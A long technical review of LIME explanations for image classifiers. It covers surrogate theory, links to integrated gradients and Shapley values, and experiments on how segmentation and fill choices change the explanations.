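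In the example with two dogs, the true score is 1 when at least one dog is visible and 0 when both are hidden. A surrogate with credits of 0 and 0 and a constant of 1 always predicts 1, so it is wrong only when both dogs are hidden. A surrogate with credits of ½ and ½ and a constant of ¼ is wrong by ¼ for all four combinations of visible and hidden dogs, but no other additive surrogate has a smaller worst error. A user who wants to know what happens when one region is hidden needs the first surrogate, and a user interested in all combinations needs the second.

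The theorem's proof picks an input on which the surrogate fails and builds a neighbourhood around it, so the failure may concern pictures that no user cares about. If the classifier is itself a simple sum over regions, the theorem places no limit on the surrogate, because the surrogate can then match the classifier on every input.

### The link to integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is an attribution method that uses the inside of the network. It starts from a reference image, changes it in a straight line into the original and averages the gradient of the class score along the way. Each pixel's attribution is this average multiplied by the pixel's total change. With $r$ for the reference image,

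$$\mathrm{IG}_u = (x_u - r_u) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\big(r + t(x - r)\big)\, dt$$

The integrated gradients formula resembles LIME's coefficient for a linear classifier, with the average gradient in place of the pixel weight $\lambda_u$. If a network is smooth enough for a linear approximation between the original image and the fill, LIME's coefficient should be close to the sum of the integrated gradients over the superpixel. Averaging matters because the gradient at the original image alone can be almost zero when the network is very confident.

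Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 1,000 from the 2017 ImageNet challenge. They ranked the superpixels by each method, then compared the top-five lists with each other and did the same for the top-ten lists. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

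| Images and network | Layers | Overlap of the top five | Overlap of the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

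If each image has 60 superpixels, the average that Garreau and Mardaoui report, two random lists would have an overlap index of about 0.05 for the top five and 0.09 for the top ten. (Their paper gives 0.06 for the top ten, which is too low for 60 superpixels.) An index of 0.35 means that the two methods share about 2.6 of their top five superpixels, so for the large networks the linear approximation predicts just over half of LIME's choice. The coefficient values differed more than the lists did.

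Lists from images with fewer superpixels would overlap more by chance. The two methods also used the same superpixels and fill. Both multiply by the difference between the pixels and the fill, so when the fill is the mean colour, both tend to favour superpixels with high internal contrast. Some of the overlap may come from this shared tendency rather than from agreement about the network.

Integrated gradients took only 20 steps per image, compared with LIME's 1,000 classifier runs, so it could be a much faster substitute when the gradients are available. But Garreau and Mardaoui did not test whether the summed gradients are good explanations. The link between LIME and integrated gradients does not hold for classifiers that are not smooth. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradients are zero, while LIME can still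 find nonzero coefficients.

### Shapley values from the same regression

Other weights turn LIME's regression into a third way of dividing credit, the Shapley value. To calculate it, start with every region hidden and reveal the regions one at a time in a random order. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in the class score when it appears, over all possible orders. With $u(S)$ for the score when the regions in $S$ are visible,

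$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big)$$

Whichever of the two dogs appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each dog comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½.

The method known as KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, obtains these values by fitting a linear surrogate without a penalty. Covert and colleagues give the weight of an image with $v$ of the $d$ regions visible as

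$$\pi(v) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{v}\, v\,(d-v)}$$

The formula divides by zero when all or none of the regions are visible. In practice, these two images get infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match their scores exactly. There are $\binom{d}{v}$ images with $v$ visible regions, so their total weight is $(d-1)/(v(d-v))$. With 100 regions, the total is 1 for images with one region visible, 1 for images with one region hidden, and 0.04 for images with half hidden. LIME's kernel instead gives an image less weight the more of it is hidden.

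The infinite weights force the surrogate to match the classifier's scores on the full and the empty image, so the credits always add up to the difference between those scores. This property, called efficiency, is the main advantage of Shapley values. Shapley values also give equal credit to regions with equal effects, give zero to regions without any effect, and add up when the scores of several classifiers are added. No other division of credit has all four properties. Occlusion and Banzhaf values have the other three but not efficiency.

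| Classifier with $p$ relevant regions | Occlusion, each region | LIME with a very wide kernel, each region | Shapley value of each region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs all of them | 1 | $1/2^{p-1}$ | $1/p$ |
| Any one is enough | 0 | $1/2^{p-1}$ | $1/p$ |

If a segmentation cuts a necessary object into five superpixels, each has a Shapley value of 1/5 and a wide-kernel LIME coefficient of 1/16. The Shapley values add up to 1, so a finer segmentation divides the credit without reducing the total. However, like the LIME coefficients, they are the same whether the classifier needs all the regions or any one of them.

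Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries, but they accept that the Banzhaf value's behaviour when players merge may be preferable for some uses. Shapley values depend on the fill as much as LIME does, because the fill determines every score $u(S)$. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to choices such as these. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

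### How a change in the scores affects the explanation

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* also gives limits on how much an explanation can change when the image changes slightly. Suppose a change of size $\delta$ in the image never changes the class score by more than $L\delta$. With fixed regions and a constant fill, the credits from each of occlusion, Banzhaf values and Shapley values then change by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L\delta$ in total. This shared bound doesn't favour any of the three.

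A second result does distinguish them, by comparing the total error in the credits with the total error in the list of all $2^d$ scores. The largest possible ratio of the first to the second is $\sqrt{d+1}$ for occlusion, $\sqrt{2/d}$ for Shapley values and $1/2^{d/2-1}$ for Banzhaf values. With 50 regions, these are about 7, 0.2 and 0.00000006.

Occlusion does worst because it uses the original image's score in every subtraction. An error in that score changes all the credits equally, so the ranking of the regions stays the same. The tiny ratio for Banzhaf values cannot be achieved in practice, since it requires averaging over all $2^{50}$ images. With a sample of 1,000, the sampling error is much larger. The paper describes its guarantees as conservative because they depend on the classifier's most extreme behaviour anywhere.

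### What the proofs leave out

All of these results assume that the regions are fixed. A slight change to a photograph may cause quickshift to divide it differently, in which case the guarantees for small changes no longer apply. Experiments are needed to measure how much the choice of segmentation matters for real networks. The guarantees also assume a constant fill colour, so they do not cover the default fill, which is the mean colour of each superpixel and changes with the image.

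The exact formulas for shapes and linear classifiers do not extend to neural networks, where only the overlap with integrated gradients provides some evidence. The limit theorem applies to networks, but it concerns the coefficients before the ridge penalty and doesn't cover selection by Lasso. It also doesn't directly cover the choice of the five highlighted superpixels. If the fifth and sixth coefficients are almost equal, a tiny error can swap their order and change which superpixel is highlighted.

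Han and colleagues make the more basic objection that LIME's surrogate doesn't approximate the classifier itself, since the surrogate's only input is a list of visible and hidden regions, while the classifier accepts any image. The surrogate can't predict how the classifier's output would change if the dog turned its head or the photograph became darker.

The proofs describe scores on perturbed images, but they don't establish that those scores reflect how the classifier treats ordinary photographs. Two classifiers can agree on every natural photograph and disagree on pictures with grey holes. For example, one might treat a grey area as missing content and the other might take it for a road. Occlusion and LIME could then give different credits for the two classifiers, even though the credits would be correct for each. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* shows that explanations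 can differ in this way, and that the risk is smaller if the fill produces realistic images.

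## Experiments on the choice of segmentation

LIME divides an image into regions before running the classifier on perturbed versions of it, and its formulas treat those regions as fixed. A segmentation algorithm normally chooses the regions by grouping similar pixels, without any information about the classifier. Several experiments have changed the segmentation while keeping the images and the classifier the same, then compared the explanations.

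### How four algorithms divide an image

Quickshift, LIME's default, treats every pixel as a point in a space with three dimensions for colour and two for position. It estimates the density of points around each one, then links each point to its nearest neighbour with a higher density. Pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form one superpixel. According to pydocs' *quickshift*, a reference page for the function, raising either the width of the kernel that smooths the density estimate or the cut-off for the distance between linked points produces fewer and larger superpixels.

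SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) works in the same five dimensions but lets the user ask for a number of superpixels, $k$. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes it as a version of k-means clustering. The algorithm places $k$ centres evenly over the image, assigns pixels to their nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give the distance between a pixel and a centre as

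$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{h}\right)^2 m^2}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in the image, $h$ the spacing of the centres and $m$ a setting for compactness. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with 49 superpixels has a spacing of 32 pixels. Suppose a pixel lies 8 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 12, and 24 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 3. With $m = 10$ the distances are 12.3 and 8.1, so the pixel joins B, whose colour it resembles. With $m = 40$ they are 15.6 and 30.1, and it joins the nearer centre A. A high $m$ therefore produces almost square superpixels that pay little attention to colour.

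The Felzenszwalb algorithm starts with every pixel as its own region and merges neighbours if the colour difference across their border is small compared with the differences inside them. Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2020) explain its settings in *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases*. A larger "scale" generally leads to larger regions, and "min_size" sets a lower limit on their size. The user can't set the number of regions, and their sizes usually vary widely.

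Watershed treats the image as a landscape in which sharp edges are ridges. Water rises from starting points called markers, and a border forms where two pools meet, so the number of markers determines the number of regions. A compact version makes it harder for the water to reach distant pixels, which gives the regions more regular shapes.

scikit-image, a Python library for image processing, includes an example that runs all four algorithms on one image. Felzenszwalb produces 194 regions, SLIC 196, compact watershed 256 and quickshift 695. A study that compares algorithms at settings like these is also comparing region sizes, and size alone can change an explanation a great deal.

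### Why region size matters

When regions are large, hiding one usually changes the class score clearly, and LIME has few coefficients to estimate, so repeated runs tend to agree. But if one region contains both a dog's head and the fence behind it, the explanation can't show which of the two the classifier used. Small regions can separate the head from the fence, but they also cut the head into pieces. When LIME hides one piece, the others may be enough to keep the score almost unchanged, so the hidden piece gets a small coefficient. Coefficients are also small if the classifier needs every piece, because with a wide kernel each of $p$ necessary pieces gets only $1/2^{p-1}$.

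Small regions also need more classifier runs. As a rough calculation, suppose that cutting every region into four gives each piece a quarter of the old coefficient and leaves the random error in a coefficient unchanged. If the coefficients from two runs of LIME had a correlation of 0.95 before the cut, the variance of the true coefficients was 19 times that of the errors. The cut divides this ratio by 16, to about 1.2, and the correlation falls to 0.54. Restoring the correlation to 0.95 would take 16 times as many perturbed images.

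### Nine segmentations of scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* measured the effect of segmentation on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on 320,000 of the scans. They then applied LIME to invoices, budgets and forms from the test set, three categories that look alike and that the network often confused.

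The experiments compared quickshift and SLIC with seven alternatives. One was a plain grid of 4 × 4 cells, and another used text boxes, the rectangles that an optical character recognition program draws around printed text. The other five kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page with a grid, which ranged from a single cell to 30 × 10 cells. In every case, LIME hid about half of the regions at a time by filling them with black, and fitted the surrogate model without a penalty. The number of perturbed images ranged from 100 to 8,000.

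The study measured rank agreement, the surrogate's $R^2$, and the insertion and deletion scores. For rank agreement, the researchers ran LIME several times on the same document with new random samples, ranked the regions by coefficient in each run and averaged Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of runs. The average is 1 if every run puts the regions in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last column below gives the insertion score minus the deletion score.

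| Segmentation | Rank agreement | $R^2$ | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
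| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

(The paper's prose gives 0.389 as the deletion score of the 4 × 4 grid and swaps the deletion scores of quickshift and SLIC. These are the values from its table of results.)

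Quickshift, LIME's default, has less than half the rank agreement of the plain grid. The study gives two reasons for such differences: text boxes and grids fit the structure of a document better, and they often produce fewer regions. The results support the second reason more than the first. Agreement is highest for the plain 4 × 4 grid, which does not follow the text, and the finest combination does worse than SLIC even though it keeps every text box whole. Among the five combinations, agreement falls steadily as the grid becomes finer, and the study also found lower agreement for individual documents with more regions. It did not compare text boxes with superpixels at equal numbers of regions, which would have separated the two reasons.

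The difference between the insertion and deletion scores measures how informative a ranking is. Both tests fill missing regions with black, so a random ranking would, on average, score the same on both. Quickshift's difference was 0.007, so its ranking was hardly better than random. Its deletion score is good because blacking out quickshift regions lowers the network's score quickly in almost any order. The text boxes have by far the largest difference, so on these documents they were best at finding what the network used.

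When the researchers added the rest of the page as a single region alongside the text boxes, the insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and the deletion score rose from 0.031 to 0.359, making the ranking worse than random. They don't discuss this change. The text boxes are the same in both rows, so the difference must come from how the background is treated. If the background stays visible when the boxes are the only regions, the insertion test starts from a page with black bars on white paper, which still shows the layout. For the other segmentations, it starts from an entirely black page. Part of the text boxes' lead over SLIC may therefore come from an easier test.

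The $R^2$ values are harder to interpret. The paper concludes that document-aware segmentations have substantially higher fidelity than superpixels, but quickshift's $R^2$ of 0.389 is higher than that of four of the seven alternatives. $R^2$ also rises from 0.244 to 0.285 as the grid grows from 10 × 10 to 30 × 10, although agreement and insertion both get worse. If the researchers computed $R^2$ on the images they used for the fit, as LIME's own code does, extra coefficients would raise it automatically. A 30 × 10 grid can have close to 300 cells besides the text boxes, more than the number of perturbed images in the smallest samples.

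### How text boxes exposed a shortcut

Many RVL-CDIP documents carry an identification code specific to their category, so a classifier can use the code without learning anything about invoices or forms. The study cites earlier research which estimated that such codes affect 25% to 50% of predictions. That research also found that covering the codes substantially lowers accuracy and that standard LIME explanations did not reveal the shortcut.

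A code covers only a small part of the page. When the regions are text boxes, the code is a region of its own, so hiding it removes the whole code and nothing else. A SLIC superpixel may contain a few digits and a lot of blank paper, with the remaining digits in the next superpixel. Hiding only one of the two leaves part of the code readable, and neither superpixel gets the credit that the whole code would get.

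The researchers checked 60 documents by hand. In 15 of them, the text-box explanation ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its rank averaged about 39 and was 71 at worst, so someone looking at a few highlighted superpixels would not have noticed it.

These numbers probably make the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. The comparison covers only the documents in which text boxes ranked the code first, so it leaves out any in which SLIC ranked it higher. In some cases there are also many more SLIC regions to rank than text boxes, which makes a low rank more likely. Covering the code in the 15 documents and rerunning the network would have shown directly whether the network relied on it. Still, earlier experiments had established that networks trained on this collection use the codes,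 so an explanation that ranks them highly is likely to be right.

LIME can reveal this shortcut with text boxes as segments because the shortcut consists of text. If a network relied on a stain, a punch hole or the width of a margin, LIME could not show this with text boxes alone, no matter how many perturbed images it used. It could show such features at least roughly with a plain grid.

### DSEG-LIME and the Segment Anything model

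For photographs, the closest equivalent of a text box is the outline of an object. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduced DSEG-LIME, which builds its regions from object outlines produced by Segment Anything (SAM), a large neural network for segmenting many kinds of images.

1. SAM proposes segments from a grid of 32 × 32 points laid over the image.
2. The program discards segments smaller than 500 pixels.
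3. It arranges overlapping segments in a tree. If most of one segment lies inside another, as a shirt lies inside the outline of a person, the smaller becomes a branch of the larger.
4. It takes the segments at the top of the tree and adds any leftover pixels to the nearest one.
5. LIME hides these segments at random and fits its linear model as usual.

A user who wants more detail can split the most important segments into their branches, such as a car into its doors and windscreen, and run LIME again. The main experiments used only the top level.

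Knab and colleagues explained the decisions of EfficientNetB4, a convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet photographs. They compared SAM with SLIC, quickshift, Felzenszwalb and watershed, and adjusted the settings of those four to produce about as many regions as SAM. The average was about 21 regions per image. Matching the number of regions removes the main weakness of the document study. Each LIME run used 256 perturbed images, with hidden superpixels filled with their mean colour. The explanation consisted of at most three superpixels with unusually high coefficients.

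Two of the tests treat the explanation as a whole. The deletion check hides the highlighted superpixels and counts the images whose predicted class changes. The preservation check hides everything else and counts the images whose predicted class stays the same. A third test, incremental deletion, removes superpixels in order of importance until the class changes and measures the area under the network's confidence curve. The table gives the results for ordinary LIME.

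| Segmentation | Deletion check, out of 100 | Preservation check, out of 100 | Incremental deletion (lower is better) | Share of image highlighted | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 72 | 77 | 1.12 | 17% | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.81 | 15% | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.57 | 12% | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 1.49 | 12% | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.79 | 12% | 2.59 |

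SAM does much better than the other segmentation methods on the deletion check, but watershed is slightly ahead on the preservation check. In a related test, the same study replaced the less important superpixels with a different background. The network kept the correct class for 63 images with SAM, compared with 19 to 36 with the other methods. SAM's advantage in preserving the decision therefore seems to depend on what fills the rest of the image.

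SAM's explanations also cover more of the image, and hiding more content is more likely to change the class. The larger area probably doesn't explain SAM's whole lead on the deletion check, because SLIC's explanations cover almost as much, yet hiding them changed the class for only 39 images, fewer than hiding watershed's smaller explanations did. The limit of three superpixels may matter more. If SLIC cuts a dog into six pieces, an explanation can highlight at most three of them, and the network may still recognise the dog from the rest. SAM often outlines the entire dog as one region, so hiding that region hides the whole dog. Knab and colleagues consider it an advantage that an object fits into one or a few superpixels. This does make the explanation compact, but it also means that the check partly measures whether the segmentation kept the object in one piece.

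On incremental deletion, SAM did worse than SLIC and watershed with ordinary LIME, but it did best with three variants of LIME that change the sampling or the fit, scoring between 0.44 and 0.50. The pattern was the same with two other networks, ResNet-101 and a vision transformer, where SAM scored 0.59 and 1.00 with ordinary LIME and 0.32 to 0.51 with the variants. None of the other four segmentations shows a comparable gap between ordinary LIME and its variants, and the paper doesn't explain why SAM does.

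SAM's lead on the deletion check held for the other networks but was smaller, at 56 against 31 to 40 for ResNet-101 and 82 against 62 to 74 for the vision transformer. The difference in area was larger for these networks. SAM's explanations covered 20% to 22% of the image, and the others covered 11% to 17%. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is less clear for networks with smaller input images. DSEG-LIME also took nearly twice as long as LIME with SLIC, and about as long as LIME with quickshift.

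Another result complicates the claim that SAM's explanations are more faithful. Knab and colleagues made explanations for EfficientNetB4, then tested the perturbed images on a second network, EfficientNetB3. Hiding the highlighted superpixels changed the outcome for 69 images, nearly as many as for EfficientNetB4. They count this in the method's favour, as a sign that the explanations capture what matters for the class. But an explanation that works about as well for another network may only be picking out the main object. A useful control would be to highlight the largest SAM segment near the centre of each photograph without running LIME. If that scored about as high on the deletion check, the check would be weak evidence about LIME's coefficients.

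The ratings came from 87 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who saw 20 of the 100 photographs with the predicted class and rated how well each explanation matched their intuitive understanding. SAM's explanations were the favourite in 1,042 of 1,740 cases, or 60%. People clearly prefer explanations that follow the outlines of objects, but this only shows that such explanations are plausible, since the raters couldn't know what the network used. Felzenszwalb had the second-highest rating but came fourth on the preservation check, while watershed had the second-lowest rating but came first on that check. Knab and colleagues also say that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works.

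### Tuning a segmentation to the task

An early experiment by Schallner and colleagues showed how much the settings can matter. They trained a ResNet-50 network to recognise malaria in microscope images of blood cells, and it reached 96% accuracy on test images. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, they used the Jaccard index to compare LIME's most important superpixel with an area marked by hand as the sign of infection.

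| Segmentation | Average overlap | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quickshift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb, tuned | 0.86 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.055 |
| SLIC, tuned | 0.96 | 0.012 |
| Compact watershed, tuned | 0.98 | 0.006 |

The researchers tuned each algorithm to maximise this same overlap, and included the untuned quickshift only for comparison. Tuning improved quickshift by 0.37, three times the difference between the best and worst tuned algorithms. So the results support tuning quickshift more strongly than replacing it, although Schallner and colleagues also conclude that other algorithms suit LIME better. Quickshift's kernel width and distance cut-off affect the number and size of superpixels, although the researchers write that quickshift offers no control over either.

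The highest values are surprising, because two people outlining the same parasite would be unlikely to agree on 98% of the area every time. The calculation may have counted background pixels outside both the superpixel and the person's outline as agreement. In that case, a tiny superpixel in the wrong place could also score close to 1, and small, compact regions would have an automatic advantage. Even a correctly calculated overlap would show only that the explanation is plausible.

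Schallner and colleagues do not claim that their ranking applies everywhere. When the relevant features are large and uneven, they expect compact watershed to do worse and think Felzenszwalb might do best. They stopped a second case study, on stress in tobacco plants, before comparing the segmentation methods, because only 81 of the 700 images showed stressed plants and the network's test accuracy was 50%.

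*Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came to the opposite conclusion about quickshift and SLIC. It found the two explanations of a sonar image similar but preferred the quickshift one because it highlighted parts of the target that the SLIC one missed. This single comparison by eye is weak evidence for quickshift, but it suggests that no algorithm will work best on every kind of image.

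Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues automated the tuning for a network trained to detect signs of cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. Their earlier experiments had shown that segmentation strongly influenced LIME's explanations of this network. Square grids broadly agreed with more sophisticated segmentations but lost much of the detail. In the new method, a genetic algorithm tries many combinations of Felzenszwalb's settings to find segmentations with a high $R^2$, a high coefficient for the most important superpixel and a small area for that superpixel. Usually no segmentation is best on all three, so the method averages the explanations from every segmentation that no other beats on all three.

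Looking for a small region with a large effect is a sensible way to locate evidence, and averaging over several segmentations makes the result less dependent on where one algorithm draws a border. However, searching through many LIME runs also favours coefficients that are high by chance. The researchers repeated the search with different random seeds and found that the heat maps agreed well, particularly in regions with high weights. They also report that the maps matched outlines drawn by medical experts, which again shows that the maps are plausible.

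### Regions drawn by hand

Users can also choose the regions themselves. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) describes a tool that lets users draw an outline around an object or upload one from another source, such as a radiologist's marking of a lesion. The tool then uses k-means clustering to divide the areas inside and outside the outline separately, so no superpixel can cross it. Users can also ask for smaller superpixels inside the outline than outside.

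This helps when colour doesn't reliably show which pixels belong together, as in an X-ray where different organs have similar brightness, or a photograph of a car behind branches. In one image of a skin lesion, quickshift produced only two superpixels inside the lesion and many small ones on the healthy skin around it, so LIME couldn't show which part of the lesion mattered.

LIMEcraft also lets users change the colour, shape or position of a region and see how the class probabilities respond. For one photograph of a harmless mole, changing the colour shifted the network's prediction from a mole, at 55% probability, to a different harmless growth, at 99.8%. LIME can't test such changes, because it only shows or hides regions. The network in this example was right only about 65% of the time, so the large shift may reflect its unreliability more than the importance of colour in skin diagnosis.

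Hryniewska and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to ten handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and measured how much the explanations changed from the originals. LIME and LIMEcraft both used k-means segmentation, but LIMEcraft also kept a hand-drawn outline around the digit. The two methods gave similar results with little noise, but LIMEcraft's explanations changed less with strong noise. This is partly due to the test's design, since noise can't move a hand-drawn outline. The test does show that some of LIME's sensitivity to noise comes from the segmentation and would remain even if the classifier ignored the noise.

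In a survey of 20 people, LIMEcraft got better ratings than LIME on every question, with the largest differences for the borders of the superpixels and the ability to change their number. Participants were divided on whether editing the image helped to find a model's weaknesses and whether they would want to use the tool again.

Hryniewska and colleagues point out that people won't mark something they don't expect to matter. Someone drawing regions on an invoice would probably outline the table, the total and the address, and leave the identification code in the background. The program would still divide the background into superpixels, but these might be large and mix the code with blank paper. It is safer to combine hand-drawn regions with a fairly fine division of everything else, though this takes more classifier runs.

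### Is segmentation more important than the method?

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, studied methods that alter parts of an image and measure the effect on the output. They report that the segmentation and the smoothing of the map affect explanation quality more than the choice among these methods does. If a study runs LIME on superpixels and RISE on a grid, the difference in their scores may therefore come mostly from the segmentation. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* notes that this and similar studies mostly deal with natural images or generic ways of explaining images, so the effect may differ in size for other material.

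In the DSEG-LIME experiments, too, the choice of segmentation mattered more than the choice of LIME variant. For a given segmentation, switching between ordinary LIME and its three variants changed the result of the deletion check by at most two images out of 100. With ordinary LIME, switching the segmentation changed it by up to 39. Knab and colleagues attribute the variants' similar results to the small number of regions, about 21 per image. With so few coefficients, 256 perturbed images give a fairly precise estimate, so better sampling can improve it only slightly. The choice of variant could matter much more for an image with several hundred quickshift superpixels.

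## Experiments on what replaces the hidden region

The segmentation determines which pixels LIME hides together, and the fill replaces them in the classifier's input. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 needs a fill because it slides small filters across the whole grid of pixels. Text is easier to handle, as *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) points out, because text classifiers are more flexible about input length, so a user can delete a word without replacing it.

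The change in class score after covering a region therefore mixes two effects. If $f(x)$ is the score of the original image, $f(x')$ the score of the perturbed image and $q$ the score the classifier would give if the region's content were simply unknown, then

$$f(x) - f(x') = \big(f(x) - q\big) + \big(q - f(x')\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the content, and the second is the effect of the fill. A drop from 0.90 to 0.40 might consist of 0.20 from the lost content and 0.30 from a grey square that resembles something else. An occlusion map shows only the total of 0.50.

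### What each fill leaves behind and what it adds

Under the formula for linear classifiers, regions that resemble their fill get almost no credit. A grey patch on a photographed grey elephant removes the wrinkles but leaves a grey mass of the same shape. On a region of another colour, the patch adds straight edges and corners. Innani and colleagues warn that solid-colour patches on microscope images create shapes that are not tissue and distort the attribution.

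LIME's default fill, the mean colour of each superpixel, adds less to the image but may also remove less from it. In *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, the classifier assigned one photograph an 83% probability of "Eskimo dog". The probability was still 77% when every segment but one was filled with its mean colour, but fell to 9% with black fill. The mean colours of many small segments form a coarse copy of the picture, in which the classifier could still recognise the dog. With this fill, LIME would have had very little variation in the probability from which to estimate its coefficients.

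*IBO* (2024), a paper on microscope images, describes two other fills meant to look less artificial. One draws each hidden pixel's value at random from the brightness values in the same image. The other, noisy linear imputation, calculates each hidden pixel from its visible neighbours and adds some noise.

Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much evidence different fills leave for a classifier. They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, replaced the bird in four ways, and ran an Inception-v3 classifier on the results. One of the four ways was inpainting, in which a neural network, in this case DeepFill-v1, fills the gap with plausible content.

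| Fill in place of the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring leaves the most evidence of the original class. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs, the average probability of that class was still 0.32. They write that blurred and greyed-out birds are three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, but the ratio for greyed-out birds is only 1.5.

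Noise leaves the bird's outline visible and may lower accuracy by pushing the classifier towards some other class. Accuracy would also fall if the fill removed the bird cleanly, so the low figure for noise does not show that it is the best fill.

### Missingness bias in convolutional networks

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how strongly classifiers react to the fill itself, a reaction they call missingness bias. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into a 14 × 14 grid of 16 × 16-pixel patches and removed more and more patches. For ResNet-50, they blacked out the removed patches. They removed patches in random order, from most to least salient, and from least to most salient, estimating salience roughly from a ResNet-50's gradients.

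When the researchers blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", no matter which patches they chose. Scattered black squares look something like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the pattern of holes rather than the visible parts of the worm.

Across the whole sample, too, blacking out half of each image at random shifted the network's labels towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Labels also changed quickly when the least salient patches, mostly background, were blacked out first. Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to compare each changed label with the original. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were largely unrelated to the picture.

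The effect also appeared with ResNet-18, InceptionV3 and VGG-16, and when the squares were filled with the mean colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel instead of black. Blur reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, and a person could still roughly identify many completely blurred photographs. Patches of 56 × 56 pixels caused less bias than small ones, which is consistent with edges being part of the problem. SLIC superpixels also caused strong bias, so irregular outlines don't prevent it.

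Agarwal and Nguyen had found a similar pattern in LIME's own perturbed images. They generated 100,000 of these images by greying out parts of 200 photographs. The classifier labelled about 20.5% of them "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). An even spread over the 1,000 classes would have given those three labels 0.3%. In one photograph of a freight car, greying out part of the car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39, but greying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003.

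### LIME explanations with eight fill colours

If LIME measured only the loss of content, the fill colour would hardly matter. Jain and colleagues tested this by running LIME with black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow fills, the eight colours made by setting each RGB channel to zero or its maximum. Each run used the 16 × 16 patches as regions and 1,000 perturbed images. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the lists of most important patches using the Jaccard index.

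For ResNet-50, the lists agreed barely more than random lists would. Two random lists of 20 out of 196 patches share only about two patches, so a user who switched from black to white fill would get a largely different explanation of the same decision.

Two features of the test probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary use. First, the colours are extreme, and explanations made with two moderate fills, such as grey and the mean colour, might agree better. Second, LIME had to estimate 196 coefficients from only 1,000 images, so some of the disagreement may be sampling error. Comparing two runs with the same colour but different random samples would show how much of it is.

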